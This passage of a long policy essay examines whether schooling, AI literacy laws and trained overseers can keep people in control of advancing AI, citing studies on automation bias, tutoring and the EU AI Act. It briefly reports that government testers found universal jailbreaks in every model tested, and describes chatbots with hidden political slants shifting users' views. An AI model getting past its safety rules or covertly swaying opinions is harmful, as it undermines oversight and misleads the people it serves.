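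Kahan and colleagues suggested that people use their reasoning skills to defend what their group believes. One person's opinion does not affect the climate, but it can affect friendships. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may lose friends, so he has a motive to find reasons not to worry. On this account, clever people are better at finding such reasons. Kahan's team later tested 2,000 Americans on climate science. *Climate science literacy unrelated to public acceptance of human-caused global warming*, a 2015 report on the results, describes the same pattern, with the highest scorers the most divided along party lines.

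This explanation has not held up well. Its main support was an experiment in which people read a table of results from a made-up study of gun control. Those who were good with numbers usually read the table correctly, but they lost this advantage when the correct answer went against their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Politics did bias people's answers, since they were about nine percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side, but being good with numbers helped them just as much when it did not. Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier team that reproduced the original result, six that failed to and three with mixed findings.

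The failed replications cast much more doubt on the explanation for why educated Americans are more divided about the climate than on the finding that they are. This pattern may also be limited to certain countries. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (Kotz, Giese and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18,281 citizens and 714 politicians in Australia, Israel and six European countries. People on the right were less convinced than people on the left that humans are changing the climate, but a university education did not widen the gap.

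They also found that politicians were far more divided than citizens. Belief, measured on a seven-point scale, was lower by 0.35 points among politicians and 0.12 among citizens for each step to the right on an eleven-point political scale. Right-leaning politicians were less convinced than right-leaning voters. About 77 per cent of the politicians had been to university, compared with 23 per cent of the citizens. A better-educated public might therefore not change much if politicians follow their parties anyway.

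Schools might do better to encourage curiosity than to teach more facts. *What it means to be science-literate* reports that people who are curious about science are more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet, whatever their politics, and more willing to read evidence that surprises them. But this is a correlation too, and teachers may not be able to make people curious.

### The AI employees' letter

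In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the nearest thing so far to the atomic scientists' campaign. They warned that AI research may soon be automated, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total kept rising. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI.

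The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down later and are not asking for a slowdown now. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which is easier for a company to do when doing so doesn't yet mean giving anything up.

The letter is mainly a test of whether specialist skill leads to restraint. Its signatories know as much about these systems as anyone, and some of them run the companies that build them. If knowledge were enough, they could slow down themselves. They say that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. Berg's biologists faced much weaker pressure, since a rival laboratory might publish first but would not threaten Stanford's survival. Many of the atomic scientists were on their way back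 to universities when they campaigned, while the AI employees still work for the companies in the race.

Congress responded slowly. In September ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation at once, citing recent incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that President Donald Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" the same week, and that the House left a day early for a recess that would last until after the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance to pass anything before the elections was essentially gone.

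Later that month the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump. It is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as letting internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Voters then became more involved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres, which the poll did not separate, had weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI.

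This fits Dewey's point that people know where the shoe pinches. A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills, and they have used their votes to decide where companies may build. This is real political control, and the voters did not need to know how AI works to exercise it. But nobody yet feels the effects of how fast a company is allowed to automate its own research, so voters would have to rely on experts to tell them it was a problem, and then on politicians to act.

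The new Congress meets in January 2027. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, and they will soon be able to demand documents and testimony. Passing laws will be harder, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in a Senate where Democrats will have 56.

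## Whether human skill can rise as fast as AI capability

Passing a law can take years, and educating a population takes decades. Whether better schooling and skills could come in time to keep AI under control depends on how fast human skill and AI capability are rising, and on whether people need to keep pace with AI at all.

### How slowly a workforce changes

Even when American schooling was expanding fastest, the average person's time in school rose by only about 0.8 years per decade of birth. At that pace, the average takes roughly ninety years to double. For people born after 1951, the pace fell to about 0.3 years per decade. Katz has extended the series to people born in 1993, and Chalkbeat, which reprints his chart, notes that schooling is still rising more slowly than it once did.

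Better schooling also takes a long time to reach workplaces. Suppose people work for 45 years, every age group is the same size, and only new entrants learn a new skill. Each year one worker in 45 retires and a trained newcomer takes the job, so half the workforce has the skill after about 22 years. If schools start now with five-year-olds, the first trained pupils leave at eighteen, and half the workforce has the skill after about 35 years, in the 2060s.

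Retraining adults shortens the wait a great deal. If courses also reach a fraction r of the untrained workers each year, then

share still untrained after t years = (1 − t/45) × (1 − r)^t

Half the workforce has the skill after about 15 years if r is 2 per cent, and after about nine years if r is 5 per cent.

This measure counts people who have taken a course, whether or not their skills improved. The OECD tests adults' skills directly, and it reported in its 2023 study that literacy and numeracy had not improved in most countries in recent decades.

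### How fast AI scores have risen

Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, fifteen experts finished assessing for the OECD how well AI could do on its literacy and numeracy tests. They thought AI could answer about 80 per cent of the literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in a pilot study in 2016. That is close to the performance of adults at Level 3 on the OECD's scale, and only about one adult in ten is above that level. They estimated that AI could answer about two-thirds of the numeracy questions, but they disagreed, partly because some imagined a program built for a single question and others a general system for all of them. They expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

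Judging by other tests, that forecast has probably come true. Schleicher reports in *ChatGPT and PISA* that AI's score on a set of the OECD's mathematics tasks for fifteen-year-olds rose from 28 to 46 per cent in a year, and its science score from 65 to 85 per cent. He dates the first result to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the rise may have been even quicker. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, cite 2024 research in which Chinese AI models answered about 90 per cent of school homework and practice questions correctly. AI has since done well on much harder tests. On the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch corrected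 the problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

METR, a research organisation, evaluates AI systems on tasks closer to those of a real job. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute, which used a stricter success rate of 80 per cent, and from Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

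These differences compound. Over three years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 48 hours if it doubled every 196 days, to 512 hours (three months of full-time work) if it doubled every four months, and to about 5,000 hours (two and a half years of work) if it doubled every 89 days. Nobody can say which rate currently holds. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that by May 2026.

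The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this problem by combining many tests into one score. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index helps show whether progress has sped up, but a point on it does not correspond to any particular amount of work.

### Comparing the two rates

Years of school and hours of task length measure different things, so dividing ninety years by four months does not show that AI is improving 270 times as fast as people. Someone with twelve years of schooling is not twice as skilled as someone with six, and a system that can do a two-hour task may be only slightly better than one that can do a one-hour task.

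The OECD's tests put people and machines on one scale, where people's scores have stayed flat while AI's have risen quickly. The study estimated that even the best-performing countries could give no more than a quarter of their workers the skills to outperform AI. But the tests were designed for people, so they leave out whatever nearly every adult can do. For example, an adult who can read a bus timetable can usually also see that the bus has broken down, but a machine with the same score may not be able to.

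Courses and AI progress both take time, so it is fairer to compare them over the same years. When a student started a three-year degree in autumn 2023, GPT-4, then the best-known model, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. By the student's last term, the longest time horizon on METR's chart was over 16 hours. A university can't redesign a degree that fast, and a school system certainly can't. If staying in control means being better than AI at the tasks it is learning, this record gives little reason to think education can keep people in control.

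### Whether directing AI takes less skill

People may not need to match AI to benefit from it. An architect can direct bricklayers without laying bricks as well as they do. Anand and Idan, in *Generative AI And The Productivity Divide*, had people study a technical subject with either ordinary resources or a language model. The model helped on average, but some people gained much more than others. Their ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained most, while their grades and prior knowledge did not.

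This is encouraging if people can learn that ability in a few weeks, but less so if it takes years of experience. In one trial, entrepreneurs in Kenya received business advice from AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) write in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that profits did not change significantly on average, because entrepreneurs who had been doing well made more than they would have without the advice and those who had been doing badly made less. Rembrand Koning, who worked on the trial, explains in Time's *Who Does AI Help the Most* that people with good judgement can pick the two good ideas out of ten.

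Directing AI probably takes less skill than matching it, at least for some tasks. But part of the skill of directing it is judgement about the subject, which is slow to teach.

### AI as a tutor

AI might also help people learn faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) cites a review which found that good human tutors raise pupils' results by about 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 36th place. Most schools can't afford a tutor for every child, but an AI tutor costs very little.

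*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate courses. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. One AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. People preparing for an admissions test have more reason to pay attention than most thirteen-year-olds, and the researchers work for Handshake AI, which has a commercial interest in AI.

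School pupils can use the same technology to avoid learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without one, but then did 17 per cent worse on a test taken without it, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports. Pupils with a second chatbot, which gave hints and withheld answers, solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone. The redesign therefore removed most of the harm but did not improve test results.

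Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county for 30 months and compared those who chose to start using AI with those who never did. Six months after starting, users scored 18 per cent higher on homework and took 45 minutes instead of 64 to finish the average assignment, but they scored 20 per cent lower on monthly exams. After about two years, their scores were 24 per cent lower on the high school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower on the college entrance exam.

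Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. The estimates are only right if users' results would have followed the same path as everyone else's without AI. The fall is also very large, about 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores. But the details fit the Turkish trial. About four-fifths of users finished their homework so quickly and with such good marks that AI was probably doing it for them, and these users account for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got nearly the same exam results. Strömberg and colleagues also found that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

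University students have done better with ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the second difference could be due to chance. Some of the first gain may reflect cheating, because the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and the gain falls to 0.15 when students who admitted doing so are excluded. Nobody broke the rules a week later. Students who had asked AI to explain things kept an advantage, while those who had it write the essay did not. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes put the average gain at 0.19.

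Gains in ordinary schools have been smaller. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach pupils instead of giving them answers, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Pupils offered it gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year, about as much as others have gained from the same practice website without AI. Almost all of them tried the tutor, but they messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions where they made a mistake. Many of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

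Even a very good AI tutor would not make human learning grow nearly as fast as METR's horizons. If AI made every school year 20 per cent more effective, thirteen years of school would teach as much as 15.6 years do now. The extra 2.6 years would equal more than three decades of progress at the pace of the high school era. But that gain would happen only once unless tutors kept improving, and the evidence from the Tennessee pupils suggests that children's willingness to use a tutor may limit the gains before the quality of the software does.

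There is less evidence on adults, although they are the people a government most needs to reach quickly. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which senior patent lawyers got better at working unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. If that pattern is common, people who already know the work learn more from AI than those who need to start again in a new occupation.

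### Whether AI still rewards education

AI could weaken the link between schooling and pay, on which the race model depends, by letting less educated people do the same work.

Cruces and colleagues tested this with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The more educated group had completed over half of a university or other tertiary course. The less educated group had finished high school but had completed half or less of such a course. Each person received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply explaining the problem and proposing a solution. A random half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set at zero.

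| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it, so access to AI mattered more than education on this task. More educated people still got slightly more out of the assistant, partly because they gave it more detailed instructions.

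Everyone then answered further questions without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had retained something, at least for a few minutes. But they were again 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated people who had used it.

This is mostly good news for control over the gains. If a tool lets a shop assistant do part of a manager's job, the pay gap could narrow without anyone going back to school. But people who relied heavily on the AI assistant did well even when they put in little time and effort. An employer who noticed this might wonder why the job needed a person at all, and then neither group would gain.

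Other experiments have had mixed results. Cruces and colleagues review studies of consultants, customer-support agents and professional writers in which the weaker performers gained most from AI. But a study of more than 160,000 software developers found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. *Time* suggests that who gains most depends on how much freedom a job gives people to make their own decisions, which fits the Kenyan result.

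These experiments measured performance, but better performance may not raise pay. In slides from 2025, Katz cites a Danish study that found little effect of language models on wages or hours so far. Chalkbeat concluded in June 2026 that nobody really knows how AI will change the link between schooling and good jobs.

AI could also lead schools to teach the wrong skills. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school system that divides pupils' time between skills. When AI makes some skills easier to teach, the system teaches more of them. It does not foresee that AI will also do work that uses those skills cheaply by the time the pupils look for jobs.

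Suppose an hour of lessons teaches one unit of either programming or negotiation, and employers pay £10 for a unit of each. An AI tutor then doubles what pupils learn in an hour of programming. At today's prices that hour is worth £20, so the school moves time away from negotiation. But if AI has cut the price of a unit of programming to £4 by the time the pupils leave, the hour was worth only £8, and the school should have moved time towards negotiation. In Peterson's model, this mismatch grows as AI spreads through the economy. It gets worse if the tutor also spares pupils the struggle that teaches them to persist.

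The model assumes that AI is best at teaching the same skills it is best at replacing. Schleicher similarly says that the things that are easiest to teach are now also easy to automate. Peterson's evidence for this assumption is slight. Twenty educators between them rated how much AI would help to teach 90 skills, with fewer than two ratings per skill on average, and a language model ranked the skills by how soon AI might replace them at work. The two rankings agreed on the order of roughly seven in ten pairs of skills. This is a correlation between two sets of guesses, but the assumption is plausible because clear rules and checkable answers make a skill easier both to teach by computer and to automate.

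A school system could escape the trap if it knew which skills would keep their value, but that is hard to predict. Even the OECD's experts could not agree on how well the AI available at the time would do on a numeracy test.

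## What AI education programmes and training laws have achieved

Governments have acted before experts have agreed on which skills will keep their value. Since 2025, several have introduced AI literacy lessons in schools, and the European Union has made employers partly responsible for AI literacy. A few governments have also hired their own specialists. These policies support different kinds of control, and hardly anyone has measured their effects.

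### Lessons for schoolchildren

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education. It set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for pupils, directed federal agencies to steer existing grants towards training teachers, and promoted AI apprenticeships. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from the European think tank Interface, the order does not require employers to take part. It does not require schools to either, because states and school districts decide what American pupils learn. The order's main aim is a workforce that can use AI, so it mostly concerns control over the gains from AI.

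In May 2025 China's Ministry of Education required primary and secondary schools to teach AI in stages. Young children try out AI tools, and older ones learn how the tools work and build small projects. Interface reports that Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million students that autumn. The city requires at least eight lessons a year, or 96 over twelve years. The ministry also told primary schools not to let pupils use open-ended chatbots on their own, a rule that protects young children however little they have learned about AI.

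UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published separate AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. The student framework lists twelve competencies, from knowing how AI techniques work to designing a system. It also covers ethics and citizenship in a society that uses AI, which makes it more relevant to political control than the American order. But the framework is advisory, so it reaches pupils only if their government or school adopts it.

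Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, thinks most AI literacy teaching leaves out this political side. In a conversation with Schleicher published by the Greek newspaper To Vima, he said pupils learn how AI works and how to use it responsibly, but hardly anything about its effects on human rights, the environment or relationships between teachers and learners. If he is right, pupils could become competent users of AI with little idea what they might ask a government to do about it.

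The OECD plans to include an assessment of media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA survey of fifteen-year-olds, which will be the first large international test of what AI education has achieved. Pupils will work with simulated internet and AI tools, and the test should show whether they can judge what such tools give them and whether they have had a chance to learn how. The results are unlikely to appear before late 2030. They will also cover only one point in time, so if pupils in countries with AI lessons do better, the reason could be the lessons, better schools in general or more practice at home.

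### What European employers have to do

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only law that requires employers across a whole economy to address AI literacy, according to Interface. Its Article 4 covers providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. It applies regardless of size or industry, so a bakery whose accountant uses a chatbot has the same duty as a bank. The article mainly supports operating control, because staff who know how a system fails are more likely to catch its mistakes.

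From February 2025, Article 4 required these organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes an amendment, proposed that November, that would have replaced the duty with encouragement. Members of the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for amendments that kept a duty on providers, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

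The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is a compromise. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company that gives its staff a suitable course therefore probably complies even if they learn little from it. The lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones, but they cited no measurement of what staff had learned under the old wording.

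Regulators never enforced the stricter version of Article 4. The National Law Review reports that supervision and enforcement were due to start on 3 August 2026, a week after the weaker wording took effect.

According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, employers need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. The regulator does advise them to keep records, because a court could treat poor AI literacy as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed. A cautious company may worry more about being sued than about Article 4 itself.

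Other programmes for adults are voluntary. Interface reports that the British government has partnered with companies such as Google and Microsoft to train 10 million workers by 2030, and that people who complete its short courses earn a digital badge. Finland's free online course, *Elements of AI*, aimed to reach 1 per cent of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people. More than two million people worldwide have enrolled since 2018, but people often do not finish free online courses.

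### Overseers of high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan. Two of its articles divide responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in it. The Omnibus left this wording unchanged, as the updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers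 and deployers* shows.

This is better designed than Article 4 because it combines a specialist skill with the power to use it. A bank clerk who spots a bad credit score can do little if her manager expects her to approve whatever the software recommends. But the law sets no syllabus for overseers and does not require them to hold a licence, as reactor operators must.

In practice, these articles will mostly support operating control, because a program that ranks job applicants does not usually interfere with attempts to switch it off. Their wording still comes closer than that of any other AI training law to supporting authority over the system.

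Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore use a hiring program released before the December 2027 date for years without having to appoint a trained overseer for it.

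### Government testers and outside auditors

Public institutes can acquire specialist skill much faster than schools can teach it, because they can hire people who already have it. When the British government set up the task force that became its AI Security Institute in 2023, the department responsible had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hiring gives a government advice from people who do not work for AI companies, although it does not increase the total number of experts.

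According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These are methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules across a range of requests. Finding one took about ten minutes of expert work for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Companies may have strengthened their safeguards partly because the testers kept getting past them, though the companies also had their own reasons to do so. The institute cannot block the release of a model that does badly, so its testers' skill supports political control only if ministers or companies act on its findings.

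Some laws rely on outside experts instead of public employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it sets no qualifications for those assessors. America's first steamboat safety law was similarly vague about inspections and had no clear effect on explosions.

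Since 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance*, a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law did not cover them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's own auditors had found at least 17 at the same companies. Enforcing such a law evidently takes inspectors who know what to look for, and New York passed it without making sure that it had them.

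### What anyone has measured

The table shows which kind of control each measure could support, and what evidence there is so far.

| Measure | Control it could support | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI lessons in American and Chinese schools | Control over the gains, and operating control of everyday tools | Mostly how many pupils take part |
| UNESCO's student framework | Political control | No known effect on pupils |
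| Article 4 of the AI Act | Operating control | No known effect on staff |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Operating control, and some authority over the system | Nothing, because they do not apply yet |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Political control, and authority over the system | Faults found in models, but not harm prevented |
| New York City's audit law | Political control | Whether employers comply |

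One reason for the gaps is that researchers have few good tests of AI literacy. In a 2024 review of the scales, Tomáš Lintner found that most asked people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it. Interface adds that the scales were designed for students and the general public, not for workplaces, and that nobody had checked whether they work across cultures. It therefore wants better tests before anyone issues certificates. The European Commission has collected more than 40 examples of good practice, according to its *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*, but a description of a workshop cannot show whether the people who attended make fewer mistakes.

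Courses can teach children facts about AI. Helen Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 25 American middle-school pupils a 30-hour online workshop, after which most broadly understood how machine learning works and could spot bias in a system. The study was small and had no comparison group, but the pupils probably learned something from 30 hours of teaching.

It is much less clear that such knowledge changes what people do. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned some of a small group of high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions 52 per cent of the time, and reading the text did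 not significantly reduce this, but those who had read it rejected more of the correct suggestions.

So the lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling good answers from bad. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 questions in 100 right, and a student working alone gets half right. If she accepts every answer, she scores 80. If a course makes her reject one answer in five at random and work those out herself, she scores 74. If another course teaches her to recognise half of the chatbot's mistakes and work those questions out herself, she scores 85. Both courses make students more sceptical, so a survey of how much students trust AI would not distinguish between the two courses.

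A longer course may not prevent this problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to assess a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who saw only correct advice scored 85 per cent on average, while those who saw deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent. The trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse, but 20 hours of training did not stop the bad advice from lowering scores.

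People who know more about AI may be worse at judging how well they perform when using it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from an American law school admissions test. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

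This is worrying because operating control depends on people noticing when they need to check. But participants in this study rated their own knowledge of AI. Someone who overrates her understanding of AI will probably overrate her test score too, and in that case the cause is a general tendency to overrate oneself, not AI literacy. An experiment that taught people about AI and then compared their confidence with that of an untaught group would help to show whether AI literacy causes overconfidence.

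People with expertise in the work itself have made a similar mistake. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then and may now save such programmers time, but people could still misjudge how much.

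Some evidence suggests that knowing about AI helps people resist persuasion by it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with chatbots, some of which had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. People's opinions moved towards the chatbot's slant, whichever party they supported, but those who said they knew more about AI moved less. This is the best sign so far that AI literacy could support political control. However, people who know about AI may differ from others in many other ways, and the researchers did not teach participants about AI.

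### Whether training leads people to use AI more

A course can also lead people to use AI more often, which may mean more mistakes even if each user becomes a little more careful. Driver education similarly increased driving in DeKalb County, where pupils who took the course got their licences sooner.

Schleicher's Jerusalem slides showed a similar pattern among teachers. In countries where more teachers had recently been trained in AI, more of them used it at work, and differences in training accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation between countries. This does not show that the training caused the use, since governments keen on AI may promote both, and teachers who already use it may ask for courses. More use does not mean better teaching either. In the conversation with Holmes, Schleicher said that teachers are cautious about AI in Japan, one of the highest-performing school systems,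 while many teachers elsewhere use it uncritically because it is convenient.

However, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found in a series of studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. A course on how AI works could therefore make people less willing to use it, while a course on writing better prompts might not. The two findings are compatible if most of the teachers' training was in skills such as prompting, but Schleicher's figures do not show what the courses taught.

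School systems could cheaply test whether AI lessons help pupils judge a chatbot's answers. A city introducing the lessons could choose half its schools at random to start a year before the others. After that year, it could give pupils in both groups the same problems and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, count how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject, and ask them how well they think they did. Beijing, with 1.8 million students, had more than enough schools for such a trial in 2025, but it started the lessons across the whole city at once.

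## Whether trained people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves

A pupil who catches a chatbot's mistake in a mathematics problem could usually have solved the problem herself. Supervising a system that does the job better than its supervisor is harder. Authority over the system depends on this supervision, because people correct or stop a system only if they notice that something is wrong. Psychologists encountered this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits decades before chatbots.

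### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who mostly watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few small movements, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct the mistake. Operators also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on operators who had run plants by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

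Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some managers made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can signal abnormal readings, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

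More training helps with much of this. Operators can practise on a simulator or run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Bainbridge thought the most reliable automatic systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work. American nuclear operators already train this way.

Training helps much less with another problem she described, in which the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." A computer can weigh more factors than a person and decide faster, so an operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. At best he can judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, his judgement is a poor standard for checking it.

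She suggested making the computer work by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. The company would then lose some of the benefit it bought the computer for, and a company with competitors may not want to accept that.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Many laws rely on a person to check an algorithm's advice. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that do this, and concluded that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do it reliably. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were right about three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which usually made the outcome worse.

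Seven of the documents called for "meaningful" oversight, meaning roughly what the AI Act requires for high-risk systems: an overseer who understands the system, can overrule it and does not rely on it too much. Green found little evidence that these conditions help. Explanations of an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust the advice more even when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green's evidence predates modern chatbots, and many of the algorithms were crude, so people were failing to supervise systems that were not especially capable.

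*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which AI-trained doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Doctors who saw only its normal advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for those who saw deliberate errors in half their cases. The researchers had planted these errors, so a doctor could in principle have spotted them, but a superhuman system's mistakes might be much harder to see.

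Long experience offers better protection against an AI's mistakes than a short course. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
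|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82 per cent | 46 per cent |

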